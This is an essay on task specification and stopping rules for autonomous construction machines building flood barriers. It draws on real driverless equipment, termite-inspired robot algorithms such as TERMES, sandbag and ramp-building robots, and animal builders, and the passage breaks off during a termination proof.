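# When should a building machine stop? Task specification and stopping rules for autonomous flood-barrier construction

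## What does it mean for a building machine to have no stopping rule?

Autonomous construction machines are excavators, bulldozers, dump trucks and rollers that dig, carry, spread and compact material with nobody in the cab. A machine's stopping rule is the condition under which it ends its work, together with what it does next. A human crew rarely needs a written rule, because a foreman looks at the job and decides when to stop. Without a foreman, somebody has to write the rule in advance. This is difficult in flood defence because an embankment could always be a little higher and nobody can prove beforehand that it is high enough.

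Take a town with an embankment 200 m long and 2 m high. The council wants it 3 m high, a figure it has from its flood engineers, and orders an autonomous machine to do the work. It could word the order in three ways:

- Raise the embankment to 3 m.
- Keep the town dry.
- Make the town as safe from flooding as possible.

At a council meeting these would pass for the same request. As instructions to a machine they are quite different.

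"Raise the embankment to 3 m" is an achievement goal, which means the machine has to meet it only once. The machine has done what the council asked as soon as *h*, the height of the lowest point on the crest, reaches 3 m, and nothing that happens later changes that.

"Keep the town dry" is a maintenance goal: it requires that there be no water in the streets at any moment from now on. A flood can show that the machine has failed, but the machine can never finish the task. It might stand idle through a dry summer, as a thermostat leaves a boiler off in warm weather, but the goal would still apply. The order also doesn't specify how much the machine should do in the dry months to prepare for the wet ones.

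A machine told to make a town "as safe as possible" has a maximising goal, which means it must increase some quantity as much as it can. Suppose the quantity is the probability that the town stays dry for the next hundred years. A 4 m bank probably gives a higher probability than a 3 m bank, and a second bank behind the first might raise it a little more. The machine keeps working until no available action would raise the probability further, which in practice could mean until the soil or the fuel runs out.

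Of the three goals, only the achievement goal ends by itself, and only if it is worded carefully. Fresh fill settles under its own weight, so a crest that stands at 3.00 m in May may stand at 2.95 m in August. A machine told to "raise it to 3 m" would have finished in May. The order "have it at 3 m" sounds the same but sets a maintenance goal, so the machine would return every summer to top up the bank.

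The machine's task specification is everything that people give it to define the task: the goal, the limits and the conditions for ending. It should include a completion test, which is the measurement or check that the machine or a person uses to decide that the task is done. For the embankment, a satellite receiver could measure the height at every metre along the crest, and the test would pass if the lowest reading was at least 3.00 m. A stopping rule based on that test might require the machine to drive to the depot, switch off and notify the council when the test passes.

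Overrun is building, or using resources, beyond what the people who set the task intended. It could be a fourth metre of height, an earth ramp the machine built to reach the crest, or a hill of spare soil kept for future repairs. Because overrun is defined by what people intended, a machine can follow its order exactly and still overrun. Under the maintenance and maximising orders, overrun is more likely to happen this way than through the machine violating its order.

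### What overrun costs when the material is earth

When a program runs too long, its owner can usually end it and restore a backup, although a payment already sent may not be recoverable. Excess earthwork is much harder to undo. Assume, for illustration, that the crest is 3 m wide and that each side drops 1 m for every 2 m outward. A bank of height *h* then has a cross-section of 3*h* + 2*h*² square metres. Over 200 m, the existing 2 m bank holds 2,800 m³ of soil, a 3 m bank 5,400 m³ and a 4 m bank 8,800 m³. The council's order therefore takes 2,600 m³, and an unwanted extra metre takes another 3,400 m³. That metre also widens the base from 15 m to 19 m, possibly onto somebody else's land. Removing the surplus requires a second job of digging and hauling, and a place to put the soil.

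Stopping too early, or at the wrong moment, can be worse. If a flood arrives when the machine has raised 150 m of the bank and left 50 m at the old height, the water goes over the low stretch. Engineers working on live flood defences plan around this. 荒木's *自律型コンクリート打設システムに挑戦した DX実証実験* describes the Shin-Maruyama project in Japan, which is raising an existing flood-control dam by 20.2 m and running trials of autonomous concrete placing. The old dam has to keep controlling floods throughout, so the builders pour the left bank first, where the work does not interfere with the old dam's discharge. They then pass floods through that part and a diversion tunnel while they build the riverbed and right-bank sections. A machine that quit at an arbitrary point in this sequence could leave the valley with less protection than it had before. The definition of a stopping rule therefore includes what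 the machine does when it stops. It has to reach a safe state, in which people can leave both the machine and the half-built structure without danger. A switch that cuts the power at any instant does not guarantee a safe state.

### Three causes of overrun

The simplest cause is that nobody wrote a completion test. "Fetch soil from the pit, spread it on the crest, compact it, repeat" describes the work well but has no condition for ending it. A human driver would fill in that condition without noticing it was missing, but the machine can't, so it continues until the pit is empty, something breaks or a person intervenes.

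In other cases the machine has a stopping test, but the test never passes. A faulty sensor can cause this, though not every sensor error does. If a receiver reads 5 cm low, the machine builds 5 cm too high, which wastes about 150 m³ of soil on the assumed embankment, but the test then passes and the work ends. If the receiver is stuck at 2.90 m, the test never passes and the machine keeps building. Measurement is still difficult on building sites because the machine keeps changing the ground it has to measure. *Robotics Under Construction* (2025), a paper on a self-driving crawler carrier for building sites, lists navigation in evolving terrain and perception under site conditions among the open challenges, and its system did not yet adapt to a changing environment.

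The target can also change. If the council sets the barrier's height at "1 m above the expected peak" in the latest flood forecast, the machine has to resume work on a finished barrier each time the forecast peak rises.

Erosion can also keep a machine working. If the machine needs a volume *V* and places *p* cubic metres a day while rain and river remove *e*, it finishes after *V*/(*p* − *e*) days, or never if *e* is at least as large as *p*. *自動施工の取組について*, a briefing from Japan's Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism (MLIT), gives a realistic pace from a beach job at Komatsu, where an operator loaded a self-driving carrier by remote control. The target was about 200 m³ a day, and the crew fell slightly short of it. At 200 m³ a day, the town's 2,600 m³ takes 13 days. If erosion removes 150 m³ a day, the same 3 m bank takes 52 days and 10,400 m³ of soil, four times as much.

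Real losses tend to come all at once. MLIT's *「i-Construction 2.0」の２年目（2025 年度）の取組成果をまとめました* (2026), a progress report, describes a site on the Kikuchi River where a sudden flood carried off 2,764 m³ of the 12,859 m³ of soil there, a little over a fifth. The construction machines' logs recorded the ground just before the flood, but the contractor needed a drone survey afterwards to measure the loss. It then brought in three extra trucks for nine days to protect the schedule. A completion test that only added up the soil placed would have missed the loss and ended the work too soon. A test that surveys the ground would have detected it, but such a test can also keep a machine replacing eroded soil indefinitely. I know of no way to choose between them without knowing how fast the site loses soil.

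The remaining cause is harder to see from the outside. The bank is at 3 m and the completion test correctly returns true, but the machine's goal still gives it a reason to continue. Every survey has some error, so a passed test means that the bank is very probably high enough. If the machine's goal amounts to making that probability as large as possible, another survey helps slightly, and so does another 10 cm of soil.

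### What driverless machines do on real sites in 2026

*New construction robots gain traction on jobsites* (Thibault, 2026) notes that for years the most successful construction robots were small machines that did repetitive chores. That is now changing. In August 2026, Bedrock Robotics (2026) announced that excavators with its equipment were digging without operators on customers' sites in the United States, including a water treatment facility in Nevada. The trade press also covered the launch in *Bedrock Robotics deploys fully autonomous excavators on jobsites* (Obando, 2026). *Autonomous Equipment Creeps Even Closer to Conventional Jobsites* (Raczon, 2026) reports that one operator supervises three driverless rollers on a new runway in Puerto Rico.

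Dam building is the closest match to the town's order. International Water Power's *How automated dam construction tackles Japan’s workforce shortage* (2026) describes driverless dump trucks, bulldozers and rollers supervised from a control room at Naruse Dam in northern Japan. *自動化施工システムA4CSEL®による DXソリューション* (出石 and 浜本, 2024) explains the system from inside Kajima, the contractor that developed it. Staff enter the work area, the number of machines and the thickness of each layer, and software turns these into a timetable. One 12-hour plan covered about 30 machines and 1,500 tasks. A control system then issues the tasks in order and checks for departures from the plan. Three people can run 14 machines from a distant control room.

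The scheduling software in this arrangement is a maximiser of sorts, since it searches for the plan that scores best on measures such as time, cost and safety. But it searches only over ways of arranging a finite list of tasks, so it cannot add more material than the plan specifies.

Other sites have similarly finite orders. A driverless excavator delivered to Switzerland in April has to dig a cut 3 m deep, 12 m wide and 1 km long, according to Asia Today's *HD현대사이트솔루션, 유럽서 무인 자율 굴착기 첫 인도* (2026). On a Japanese road embankment in MLIT's briefing, a roller drives at a set speed for a set number of passes over a set number of lanes. This stopping rule is robust because a fixed count of passes always ends. But the count measures effort rather than soil density, which is what the engineers care about.

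Many of these machines also halt when someone comes close. Bedrock's excavators stop until the area is clear, and the Naruse machines have an automatic stop and restart, according to Kajima, Maeda, Takenaka Civil Engineering Joint Venture's *A4CSEL*. This safety feature is valuable, but it only pauses the work and doesn't set an end to the task.

People currently decide what the job is, and so where it ends. At level 3 of MLIT's scale of autonomy, several machines work together on tasks that people assign, while at level 4 the system assigns the tasks. The ministry places dam sites at level 3 and lists no example at level 4. It counted only nine public works with autonomous machines in the 2025 fiscal year, up from four the year before, though these now include river and coastal works. Companies intend to go further. Bedrock Robotics says it is moving toward fleets that "self-orchestrate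 entire scopes of work", which would shift at least some of the task-setting to the machines. Flood work by climbing robots is further off. Harvard SEAS's *Robotic construction crew needs no foreman* (2014) suggested that successors to its foam-brick builders could lay sandbags before a flood.

There is no known case of a flood-barrier robot building past its order. The wider record is limited but consistent with this. MLIT confirmed no serious workplace accidents in its trial works of fiscal 2024 and 2025, and 出石 and 浜本 report none at Naruse from 2020 to mid-2024. However, neither finding came from a search for overrun, and a roller that made ten needless passes without injuring anyone would not appear in an accident count. Answering the question for construction as a whole would require a search of incident databases. The lack of reported accidents is also weak evidence about open-ended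 orders, such as keeping a town dry, because the machines described here have only been given finite plans.

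## What tells existing construction robots, and building animals, to stop?

Driverless machines on today's building sites stop when they finish their list of tasks. Laboratory robots and building animals work with less supervision, and some of them climb on what they are building, so they are a better guide to what a flood-barrier machine might do on its own. They stop for one of three reasons: they have filled every place in a finite plan, they have used up a fixed quantity of material, or the cue in their surroundings that triggered the building has gone away.

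### A finite plan: the TERMES robots

TERMES, developed at Harvard, is a team of small climbing robots that build with foam bricks. *Designing Collective Behavior in a Termite-Inspired Robot Construction Team* (Werfel, Petersen and Nagpal, 2014) describes a team of three robots with 48 bricks, each 21.5 cm square and 4.5 cm thick. A robot carries one brick at a time and can climb or descend a step one brick high, but not two. No central computer directs the robots, and none of them can see the whole site. They coordinate by stigmergy, which means that each builder responds to the structure as earlier work has left it. The zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé coined the word to describe how termites build.

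The user supplies the target structure. Before work starts, a program converts it into a map of the ground. Each square on the map has a planned height in bricks, and arrows between neighbouring squares give the direction of travel, never forming a loop. Every robot carries the same map and runs the same short program, Algorithm 2.

Line 1 of Algorithm 2 opens a loop. In lines 2 to 5 the robot gets a brick from the supply, goes to the structure, follows its edge counterclockwise to the entry point and climbs on. Line 6 opens an inner loop that lasts as long as the robot is on the structure. In line 7 the robot moves to a "next" square, which is one that an arrow leads to and whose planned height is within one brick of that of the square it is leaving. In line 8 the robot checks whether a brick may go where it now stands. If so, it moves one square further (line 9) and puts the brick down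 on the square it has just left (line 10). Lines 11 and 12 interrupt these steps when another robot is close ahead.

Line 8 decides where the building ends. Write *h* for the current height of the robot's square and *H* for its planned height. A robot with a brick may place it only if:

- the square is still below its planned height, *h* < *H*;
- every square with an arrow into this one is either higher than it or already at its own planned height;
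- every square that this one has an arrow to is level with it, except where the plan has a step of more than one brick, which robots never cross.

The second and third conditions keep the structure climbable. Only the first compares the square's current height with the height planned for that square. No line exits the outer loop, so the program keeps running even if building ends.

For example, a wall five squares long might have planned heights of 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1. Square 1 holds the seed, a brick that people place beforehand to mark the start, and the robots travel from square 1 to square 5. The plan has nine bricks, including the seed, so the robots have eight to add. The first robot moves from the seed to square 2, which is empty. Square 1 is higher and square 3 is level, so the robot steps on to square 3 and puts its brick on square 2. The second robot may not add to square 2, because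 square 3 is now lower, so it moves on and puts its brick on square 3. The middle column below shows what happens when the robots continue this way, with one on the wall at a time. The right-hand column shows what happens without the condition *h* < *H*.

| Bricks added | Heights with the height test | Heights without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
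| 2 | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 2, 1, 0, 0 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 2, 1, 1, 0 |
| 5 | 1, 2, 2, 1, 0 | 1, 2, 2, 1, 0 |
| 6 | 1, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 1, 3, 2, 1, 0 |
| 7 | 1, 2, 2, 2, 1 | no robot can climb past square 1 |
| 8 | 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 | |

With the height test in place, the eighth brick completes the wall. A ninth robot climbs on, finds *h* = *H* on every square, walks off the far end with the brick still in its gripper and returns to the supply. (Read literally, line 2 would then have it pick up a second brick, because Algorithm 2, unlike Algorithms 3 and 4 in the same document, doesn't first check whether the gripper is full.) The robots add no more material, but they keep using energy and wearing out until someone switches them off.

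Robots without a height test jam before they finish the wall. They first depart from the behavior of robots with the test at the sixth brick, when square 2 has reached its planned height of 2. Square 1 is at its planned height and square 3 is level with square 2, so the two remaining conditions hold and the robot raises square 2 to three bricks. The seed next to it is one brick high, and the next robot cannot climb the two-brick step. Building stops with the wall too high at square 2, too low at squares 3 and 4, and missing at square 5. On the real hardware, an extra entry brick stands in front of the first square of the plan. If the robots check that first square too, they jam one brick earlier, at heights of 3, 2, 1, 0 and 0.

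The jam comes from the second condition, which a square at its planned height satisfies no matter how high the next square is. This is harmless while the height test works, because planned heights along the robots' route never differ by more than one brick. So the height test was also helping to keep the wall climbable. The TERMES robots jam because they have to climb what they build, so a jam can't be relied on to stop a larger machine such as an excavator that reaches up from the ground.

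Werfel and colleagues prove by contradiction that the complete algorithm doesn't jam. Suppose that bricks are missing but no robot may place one anywhere. Then each unfilled square must depend on a neighbour that is also missing a brick. Two neighbours can never depend on each other, so one can follow the chain of unfilled squares without turning back. The arrows contain no loops, so the chain must end at a square that doesn't depend on any missing brick. A robot may place a brick there, which contradicts the assumption. Since the robots place bricks only where the plan calls for them, they end up with exactly the planned structure.

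That result assumes the robots know where they are. A TERMES robot works out its position by counting squares from the seed. In one test, a robot built a three-brick staircase ten times over about four hours. People corrected minor errors by hand, and six times they had to put the robot back on the ground and reset it, twice because it had mistaken a brick for the end of the structure. On the finished example wall, a robot whose count is one square short would walk off the end, mistake the bare ground there for an empty square 5 and lengthen the wall by a brick. TERMES robots never remove bricks, so the extra one would stay.

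### What the robots do after the wall is finished

Because the loop has no exit, the robots also repair damage. If someone takes the top brick off square 3, the next robot to arrive finds *h* = 2 and *H* = 3 and puts a brick back. Werfel and colleagues demonstrated this on hardware by changing a structure while a robot worked on it, and the robot needed no special response. Repair works only if the damage leaves a shape the robots could have built themselves. If a flood took the single brick on square 5, square 4 would end in a two-brick drop and robots could not get down.

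In terms of the town's three orders, TERMES appears to have an achievement goal but behaves as if it had a maintenance goal. The user gives the robots a picture of a finished wall, and they keep the wall matching that picture indefinitely. The picture therefore limits how much material can be in the wall at one time, but not how much the robots use in total. If the river removes a brick a day, the robots will replace it each day until they run out of bricks.

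In the laboratory, a person maintained that supply by putting out a new brick each time a robot took one. People also replaced the batteries, which lasted 45 to 90 minutes. They could end a run at any time by no longer supplying bricks or batteries. The robots have one rule for leaving work. A robot that has waited too long to get onto the structure leaves the area, then returns after a random interval. This rule reduces crowding but doesn't test whether the job is done.

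Werfel, Petersen and Nagpal (2011), in *Distributed Multi-Robot Algorithms for the TERMES 3D Collective Construction System*, had already used the same arrangement in a simpler program for structures with a single path. That program is also an endless loop in which a robot attaches a block only where the plan specifies one. The paper also estimates how long building takes. For *N* blocks and a fetching time *L*, one robot needs time on the order of *N*(√*N* + *L*) to *N*(*N* + *L*), while *N* robots that never get in each other's way need time on the order of *N* + *L*. The robots don't use these estimates, but a supervisor could use them to decide when to check on the work.

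### Bricks that mark a finished branch

When a structure's shape is partly random, no map fixes the size of each part, so the robots need a way to record that a part is finished. Algorithm 4 builds a straight main path of fixed length with side paths of random length. A robot that reaches the end of a side path usually extends it by a brick, but with probability *K* it stacks the brick on top of one already there. Robots that later reach this double-height marker treat the side path as complete and stop extending it.

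The decision to end a side path is thus random, and the brick stores the result. The average number of further bricks before the marker goes down is (1 − *K*)/*K*, which is nine if *K* is 0.1. At that setting, about one side path in 200 would receive 50 or more further bricks. Every side path eventually ends, but the rule sets no maximum length, and anyone building next to a neighbour's field would want one.

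Algorithm 5 gives each robot a little memory. A robot that meets a marker on a side path remembers which path it was, comes round again and stacks a second marker where that path leaves the main one, so that other robots no longer turn off there. A robot can also, with some probability, close a junction before any robot has started the side path. Once markers have closed all the side paths and the main path has reached its length, the robots keep walking up and down with bricks they cannot place, as they do under Algorithm 2.

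Markers of this kind suit a team without radio because any robot can read them, including one that arrives after the robot that placed them has broken down. But they share the weaknesses of the building material. If water lifts a marker off a side path, the end of that path looks like an ordinary unfinished end, and the next robot will probably extend it.

Algorithm 6 comes closest to a proper completion test. It puts a planned structure, such as a small tower, at the end of each side path. If that structure has only one route through it, a robot that reaches the end of the route still carrying its brick concludes that the structure is complete. This follows from the no-jam proof, because if any brick had been missing, the robot could have placed its own somewhere on the route. If there are several routes, the robot may have missed the unfinished part, and Werfel and colleagues write that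 it is then "less straightforward for a single robot to verify that the structure has been completed".

A straight flood wall has only one route, so this test would require nothing extra there. Adding one line to the program ("if you leave the wall with your brick, return the brick and switch off") would turn the test into a stopping rule. The robots would then no longer repair the wall, and whoever wrote the line would have to decide whether that is acceptable.

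### A fixed count: thirty bags of rice

The laboratory experiment most like sandbagging used bags of rice weighing about 100 g each. In *Bio-inspired construction with mobile robots and compliant pockets* (Soleymani, Trianni and colleagues, 2015), a wheeled robot 17 cm across built a barrier about 120 cm long and 10 cm wide between a "safe" and an "unsafe" part of a small arena. Four landmarks showed the robot where the barrier should run. It had no plan of the barrier's height, and its task was to stack 30 bags. The median rate over 20 trials was 0.72 bags a minute, or a little over 40 minutes for a barrier.

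The robot chose the spot for each bag at random, with odds that depended on the bags already there. It drove along the barrier with a bag, and at each control step, meaning each moment at which its program made a decision, it stopped to place the bag with probability

*P* = *k*/(1 + *a*²*N*²)

where *N* is the number of bags it could see within 8 cm to either side along the barrier. The experiments used *k* = 0.05 and *a* = 2. With no bags nearby the chance is 1 in 20 per step. With one bag it drops to 1 in 100, with four to 1 in 1,300 and with ten to about 1 in 8,000. A second rule then pulled the bag toward the middle of the existing pile, so that the barrier stayed narrow.

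The formula is good at spreading bags evenly, but it never makes the robot stop. Although the robot becomes less likely to add to a pile as it grows, *P* never reaches zero, so a robot that keeps driving up and down will eventually place its bag, however many are there. If it could detect every bag, adding the next one to a single spot would take 20 + 80*N*² steps on average. Ten bags would take about 23,000 steps in total, and twenty about 198,000.

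In practice the slowdown would be weaker, because the camera cannot detect a bag that other bags cover completely. In a tall pile, *N* therefore includes mainly the outer layer. The pile could double in height with little change in *N*, and the robot would keep adding bags at about the same rate.

Each run therefore ended when the count reached 30. The robot's program has three states, for exploring, loading and unloading, and none for being finished. A person put out a new bag each time the robot took one, so the robot didn't need to know the total. Likewise, no robot kept a tally for the group in simulations with up to eight robots and a 112-bag barrier. The robots responded to the structure and to one another's positions. The simplest counter for a swarm like this is a heap that contains the right number of bags, which also caps the budget.

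Like the roller's count of passes, a count of bags measures the work and not the result. The 20 trials still turned out well. The median largest gap between neighbouring bags, measured from centre to centre, was 10.5 cm, less than the 12 cm length of a bag. But the researchers, not the robot, measured this with a depth camera above the arena, and a run that left a hole in the middle would also have ended at 30 bags. The count would not reflect any loss to a flood like the one on the Kikuchi River either. It does guarantee that the robot never uses more than 30 bags.

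### A cue from outside: wasps and beavers

Many animals build without a count or a drawing. A cue in their surroundings triggers the work, and they stop when the cue goes away. The town's machine would work the same way if it were told to keep adding soil while there is water in the street. Such a builder stops at the right moment only if building removes the cue and nothing else produces it.

Mud wasps of the genus *Paralastor* can keep building when something interferes with the sign they use to stop. The wasp covers its nest entrance with a funnel made of a straight stem and a rounded bell, and it starts the bell once the stem is long enough. *The significance of building behavior in the evolution of animal architecture* (Sugasawa and Pritchard, 2022) reviews experiments in which Smith altered the nest during construction. When he buried part of the stem, leaving less of it visible, the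 wasp kept building the stem. When he made a hole in the top of a nearly finished funnel, the wasp could build a whole new funnel on top of the old one.

The second funnel is a clear case of overrun. The wasp already had a funnel and only needed to patch it. But its rule has the form "when the structure is in this state, do that", and a hole in the wrong place looked to the wasp like the cue to start a funnel. Under normal conditions this kind of rule is very practical because, as Sugasawa and Pritchard point out, an insect can leave or join a nest at any stage and still do the right thing next. They also note that other species, such as paper wasps, are more flexible about which cues move them from one stage to the next.

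For beavers, the sign appears to be the sound of running water. The biologist Lars Wilsson kept beavers and watched them closely, and in *My Beaver Colony* (1968) he complained that no systematic study had fully described their behavior on land, under water and in their tunnels. Two popular articles retell his experiments. According to Gizmodo's *How to Manipulate a Beaver*, young beavers in running water built dams with the same techniques as their parents, while beavers in still or silent water dug burrows and built nothing. When Wilsson played them a recording of running water through a loudspeaker, they started to build over the speaker. If he put it inside a concrete wall, they stacked mud and sticks against the wall. Mental Floss' *The Sound of Running Water Puts Beavers in the Mood to Build* adds that they built on a dry concrete floor when the sound came from there.

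In a stream, sound is a sensible guide because water makes noise where it runs through a gap, and plugging the gap stops the noise. With the loudspeaker, mud on a dry floor plugs nothing and the recording keeps playing. Wilsson also tested the reverse case, using a clear pipe through which water visibly but silently left the dam, so the dam needed repair but there was no sound to signal it.

These experiments are better evidence about where and when beavers start than about when they stop. Neither retelling gives the size of the piles or indicates whether the beavers gave up on a speaker that stayed loud. The mud may have muffled the sound enough to end the work in the usual way. It would also be rash to conclude that beavers build purely by reflex. They have other things to do besides building, and Sugasawa and Pritchard write that researchers don't think vertebrate builders such as birds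 follow wasp-like rules.

An animal may stop working on something because it has other things to do. New Caledonian crows make hooked tools from forked sticks. Sticks cut from the branch have deeper hooks and extract food faster than sticks pulled off it, but the crows still use both methods. Sugasawa and Pritchard suggest that pulling may persist because it takes fewer actions and leaves more time for foraging or watching for danger. If they are right, the crows accept a worse tool to save time. A flood-barrier machine with a single task has no other use for its time, so it lacks this reason to stop unless the people who specify the task include a penalty for time spent building.

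Suppose the town's machine adds soil whenever a moisture sensor on the dry side of the embankment reads wet. If water is coming over the crest, raising the crest dries the sensor and the machine stops. But if the water comes from rain, a burst main or seepage under the bank, extra height won't dry the sensor, so the machine keeps adding soil.

### When the building renews the cue: termites

Termites may follow a cue that their own building sustains, whereas with wasps and beavers an experimenter had to tamper with the cue. In *Substrate evaporation drives collective construction in termites*, Facchini, Rathery and colleagues (2024) put groups of 50 workers and five soldiers of *Coptotermes gestroi* on a disc of damp clay with loose pellets to carry. Some discs had two small clay pillars, and others had a low clay wall. The termites picked up pellets more or less everywhere but dropped them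 mostly on the tips of the pillars and along the edge of the disc. In 7 of the 11 experiments with a wall, they concentrated on its two upper ends.

The wall was included to distinguish a preference for height from a preference for curvature. Its top edge is equally high all along, so a preference for height would have spread the pellets along it, while its ends are the most sharply curved part. However, curvature could not explain building at the edge of the disc, where the clay sloped gently down to the dish. Water evaporates quickly at all the favoured places. Facchini and colleagues confirmed this by soaking an identical set-up, without termites, in salt water. Salt built up where the water evaporated fastest, and these places closely matched those where termites had built.

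This cue guides where a termite puts a pellet, but it gives the colony no signal to stop, because a pellet on the tip of a pillar makes a new, slightly higher tip. Facchini and colleagues expect the roughness of fresh deposits to concentrate evaporation there even more. They also suggest that, where the ground is not constantly wet, moisture in newly dropped pellets would keep evaporation going and make building "self-sustainable". Their experiments provide little evidence about how building ends, since wet cotton under the dish kept the clay damp throughout.

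Carey, Bardunias and colleagues (2021), in *Validating a Termite-Inspired Construction Coordination Mechanism Using an Autonomous Robot*, report field observations of another termite, *Macrotermes michaelseni* in Namibia. Its mounds grow almost entirely during or soon after the rainy season, with little or no growth in the dry season, when the workers bring up much drier soil. So the weather seems to end the work, whatever size the mound has reached.

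Carey and colleagues built a robot to find out whether humidity alone could produce such behaviour, which is hard to test on living termites because they sense so many other things. The robot worked on a floor of absorbent tiles at the open end of a short tunnel. It fetched a foam block from the back of the tunnel, moved forward in small steps and measured the relative humidity just above the floor. When the humidity fell below 75%, it placed the block against the nearest wall or previously placed block. As it drove, it dripped water on the tiles, much as termites add wet soil.

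The researchers ran at least six trials in each of three conditions:

- In still air, the dripped water and the new blocks kept the humid zone growing, and the robot extended the tunnel further and further outward.
- With a fan blowing across the opening, humidity dropped close to the tunnel mouth and the robot walled the tunnel off.
- With an empty water tank and no fan, the robot also closed the tunnel.

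The robot ran the same program every time, so the air and the water supply determined whether it extended the tunnel or closed it. The program's loop ended when no gap wider than 5 cm remained between blocks or when the robot had placed 14 blocks. The robot could meet the first condition by closing the tunnel but not by extending it, so in still air only the 14-block limit could end the run. Carey and colleagues were studying termites and presumably added that limit for convenience, but it shows that a builder needs a separate limit when its work keeps renewing the cue to build.

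The same rule can also prevent the robot from starting. If the humidity is above the 75% threshold everywhere, the robot never finds a place for its first block. A cue-driven flood machine could likewise sit idle before a flood because its sensor is still dry.

### What ends the work of Romu, the sheet-pile robot?

Of the robots here, Romu comes closest to real flood works. Researchers at Harvard's Wyss Institute designed it to build walls from sheet piles, interlocking steel plates that stand upright in the soil. According to Boettner's *Laying the ground for robotic strategies in environmental protection*, the robot raises its body on its four wheels, grips a pile and lowers itself, so that its weight and a vibrating hammer press the pile into the ground. It then grips the pile higher up and repeats the stroke. When the pile is deep enough, Romu moves forward and installs the next one so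 that the two interlock. The team tested Romu in a laboratory sandbox and on a beach, and lists building flood barriers ahead of hurricanes among its possible future uses.

Each pile is thus complete when it is deep enough, but Boettner mentions no such test for the wall. When Romu runs out of piles, it "may return to a supply cache to restock", so running out does not necessarily end the work. *Autonomous Sheet Pile Driving Robots for Soil Stabilization* (Melenbrink and Werfel, 2019) describes the product as "continuous linear structures", which also implies no particular length. The robot's software or the operator's instructions may well set a limit. *Autonomous anchoring for robotic construction* (Melenbrink, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2020) discusses using piles as a foundation for something else, in which case the plan of the later structure would determine when to stop driving piles.

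It is less clear what would stop the swarms that the Wyss team has simulated. In those simulations, groups of Romu robots used cues such as the steepness of the slope to build walls in effective places. Steepness is a reasonable guide to where a wall would help, but a slope is still steep just after a wall has been built across it. Unless the robots also take account of existing walls, they will keep adding more until they run out of piles or a person calls them back.

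## When does a machine build its own supports, and does that process end?

A robot that can climb only one block at a time cannot reach the top of a ten-block tower unless it has something to climb on. Several research groups have designed robots that build their own staircases, ramps or steps. These supports are a means to the goal, like a bricklayer's scaffolding, and count as overrun only if nobody planned for them. Whether they stop growing depends on the rule the robot follows to build them.

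### Temporary staircases

In the basic TERMES system, robots can build only shapes they can climb. In their 2011 paper, Werfel and colleagues extended the system to shapes with sheer sides, such as towers, by letting the robots remove blocks as well as add them.

The user marks which blocks are permanent and which belong to the staircase. A program then works out two routes. The full route climbs one staircase, crosses every square of the permanent structure once, and comes down a second staircase right beside the first. The short route goes up the first staircase and straight down the second.

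The robots build everything along the full route. If a robot reaches the end of that route still holding its block, which again indicates that the structure is complete, it discards the block and switches to demolition. It then follows the short route with an empty gripper until it has stepped down a level, turns round, picks up the block it has just stepped off and carries it away. The robots remove the staircase one layer at a time from the top, working through each layer from the end of the route back toward the start. The other robots don't need a message to start demolition. Each one switches when, at the point where the two routes part, it meets a cliff it can't climb on the way to the permanent structure, which indicates that demolition has begun.

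Supports can take far more material than the structure itself. Suppose the tower is ten blocks high and covers two squares, so it contains 20 blocks. Each staircase has columns of one to nine blocks, so the pair takes 90. A tower twice as high needs 40 permanent blocks and 380 temporary ones.

Unlike the construction program, the demolition program ends because its loop runs only until the staircase is gone. But the robots then can't reach the top of the tower to repair it. The cliff that triggers demolition is also ambiguous, because a flood could leave the same kind of cliff by washing the top off the staircase halfway through construction. The next robot would then start demolishing the staircase beside an unfinished tower.

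### A rule for building ramps

On rough ground, people may not know in advance where a staircase should go. In *Distributed Amorphous Ramp Construction in Unstructured Environments*, Napp and Nagpal therefore give robots a rule for building ramps wherever they get stuck. The robots build with shapeless material such as foam, mud or sandbags. Napp and Nagpal suggest several uses, including building levees in disaster areas.

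Consider the site from the side, with *h*(*x*) as the height of the surface at position *x*. Three numbers describe what the robot can drive over:

- *K* is the steepest slope it can climb or descend.
- *ε* is the tolerance, the largest sudden step it can cross.
- *d* is a short distance, such as the length of the robot, over which these limits apply.

The surface is climbable if every two points *x* and *y* no more than *d* apart satisfy

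|*h*(*x*) − *h*(*y*)| ≤ *ε* + *K*|*x* − *y*|.

If two points violate this condition, the robot deposits material on the lower one, *x*. The deposit must be at least *ε* high and at most *h*(*y*) − *h*(*x*) − *K*|*x* − *y*|, where *y* is the higher point. For example, suppose *K* is 0.5, *ε* is 10 cm, and *y* is 40 cm from *x* and 1 m higher. The robot can manage a difference of only 30 cm over that distance, so it puts between 10 and 80 cm of material on *x*. It repeats this until no two points violate the condition.

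The upper limit on each deposit prevents the ramp from growing larger than it needs to be. Imagine a line descending at slope *K* in both directions from every point of the original ground. The highest of these lines at each position form an envelope:

*P*(*x*) = the maximum over all *y* of *h*(*y*) − *K*|*x* − *y*|.

Napp and Nagpal prove that the envelope *P* is the lowest surface that robots can build by only adding material while keeping every slope at or below *K*. Any such surface *g* must be at least as high as the ground, *h*(*y*), at each point *y*, and can fall by at most *K*|*x* − *y*| between *y* and *x*. So *g*(*x*) is at least *h*(*y*) − *K*|*x* − *y*| for every *y*, and therefore at least *P*(*x*). For a 3 m wall on level ground with *K* = 0.5, the envelope is a straight ramp that starts 6 m away and meets the top of the wall. Because the robot can cross small steps, it may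 stop with a rougher ramp slightly below the envelope.

A second version of the algorithm also controls the robot's driving. The robot heads for its goal until it detects a place it can't pass, deposits material on the lower point, backs up by 2*d* and tries again. It backs up because the fresh lump may be too steep. In that case the robot adds material in front of the lump, and the ramp grows backward from the wall. The program ends when the robot reaches the goal.

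### Why the number of deposits is finite

The termination proof combines a ceiling on the structure with a minimum size for each deposit.

The envelope is the ceiling for every deposit. The top of a deposit at *x* is no higher than *h*(*y*) − *K*|*x* − *y*|, the height at *x* of one of the lines that make up the envelope. Napp and Nagpal model each deposit as a cone whose sides fall at a slope *K*<sub>D</sub>, steeper than *K*, so the rest of the deposit stays under the envelope too. No deposit creates a high point that needs a bigger ramp, so the envelope does not change during construction.

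Each deposit also adds at least some fixed volume *v*, because it rises at least *ε* above the surface at its centre and the surrounding surface cannot rise steeply enough to cover it completely. Every deposit therefore uses up at least *v* of the volume *V* between the original ground and the envelope, so the robots can make at most *V*/*v* deposits.

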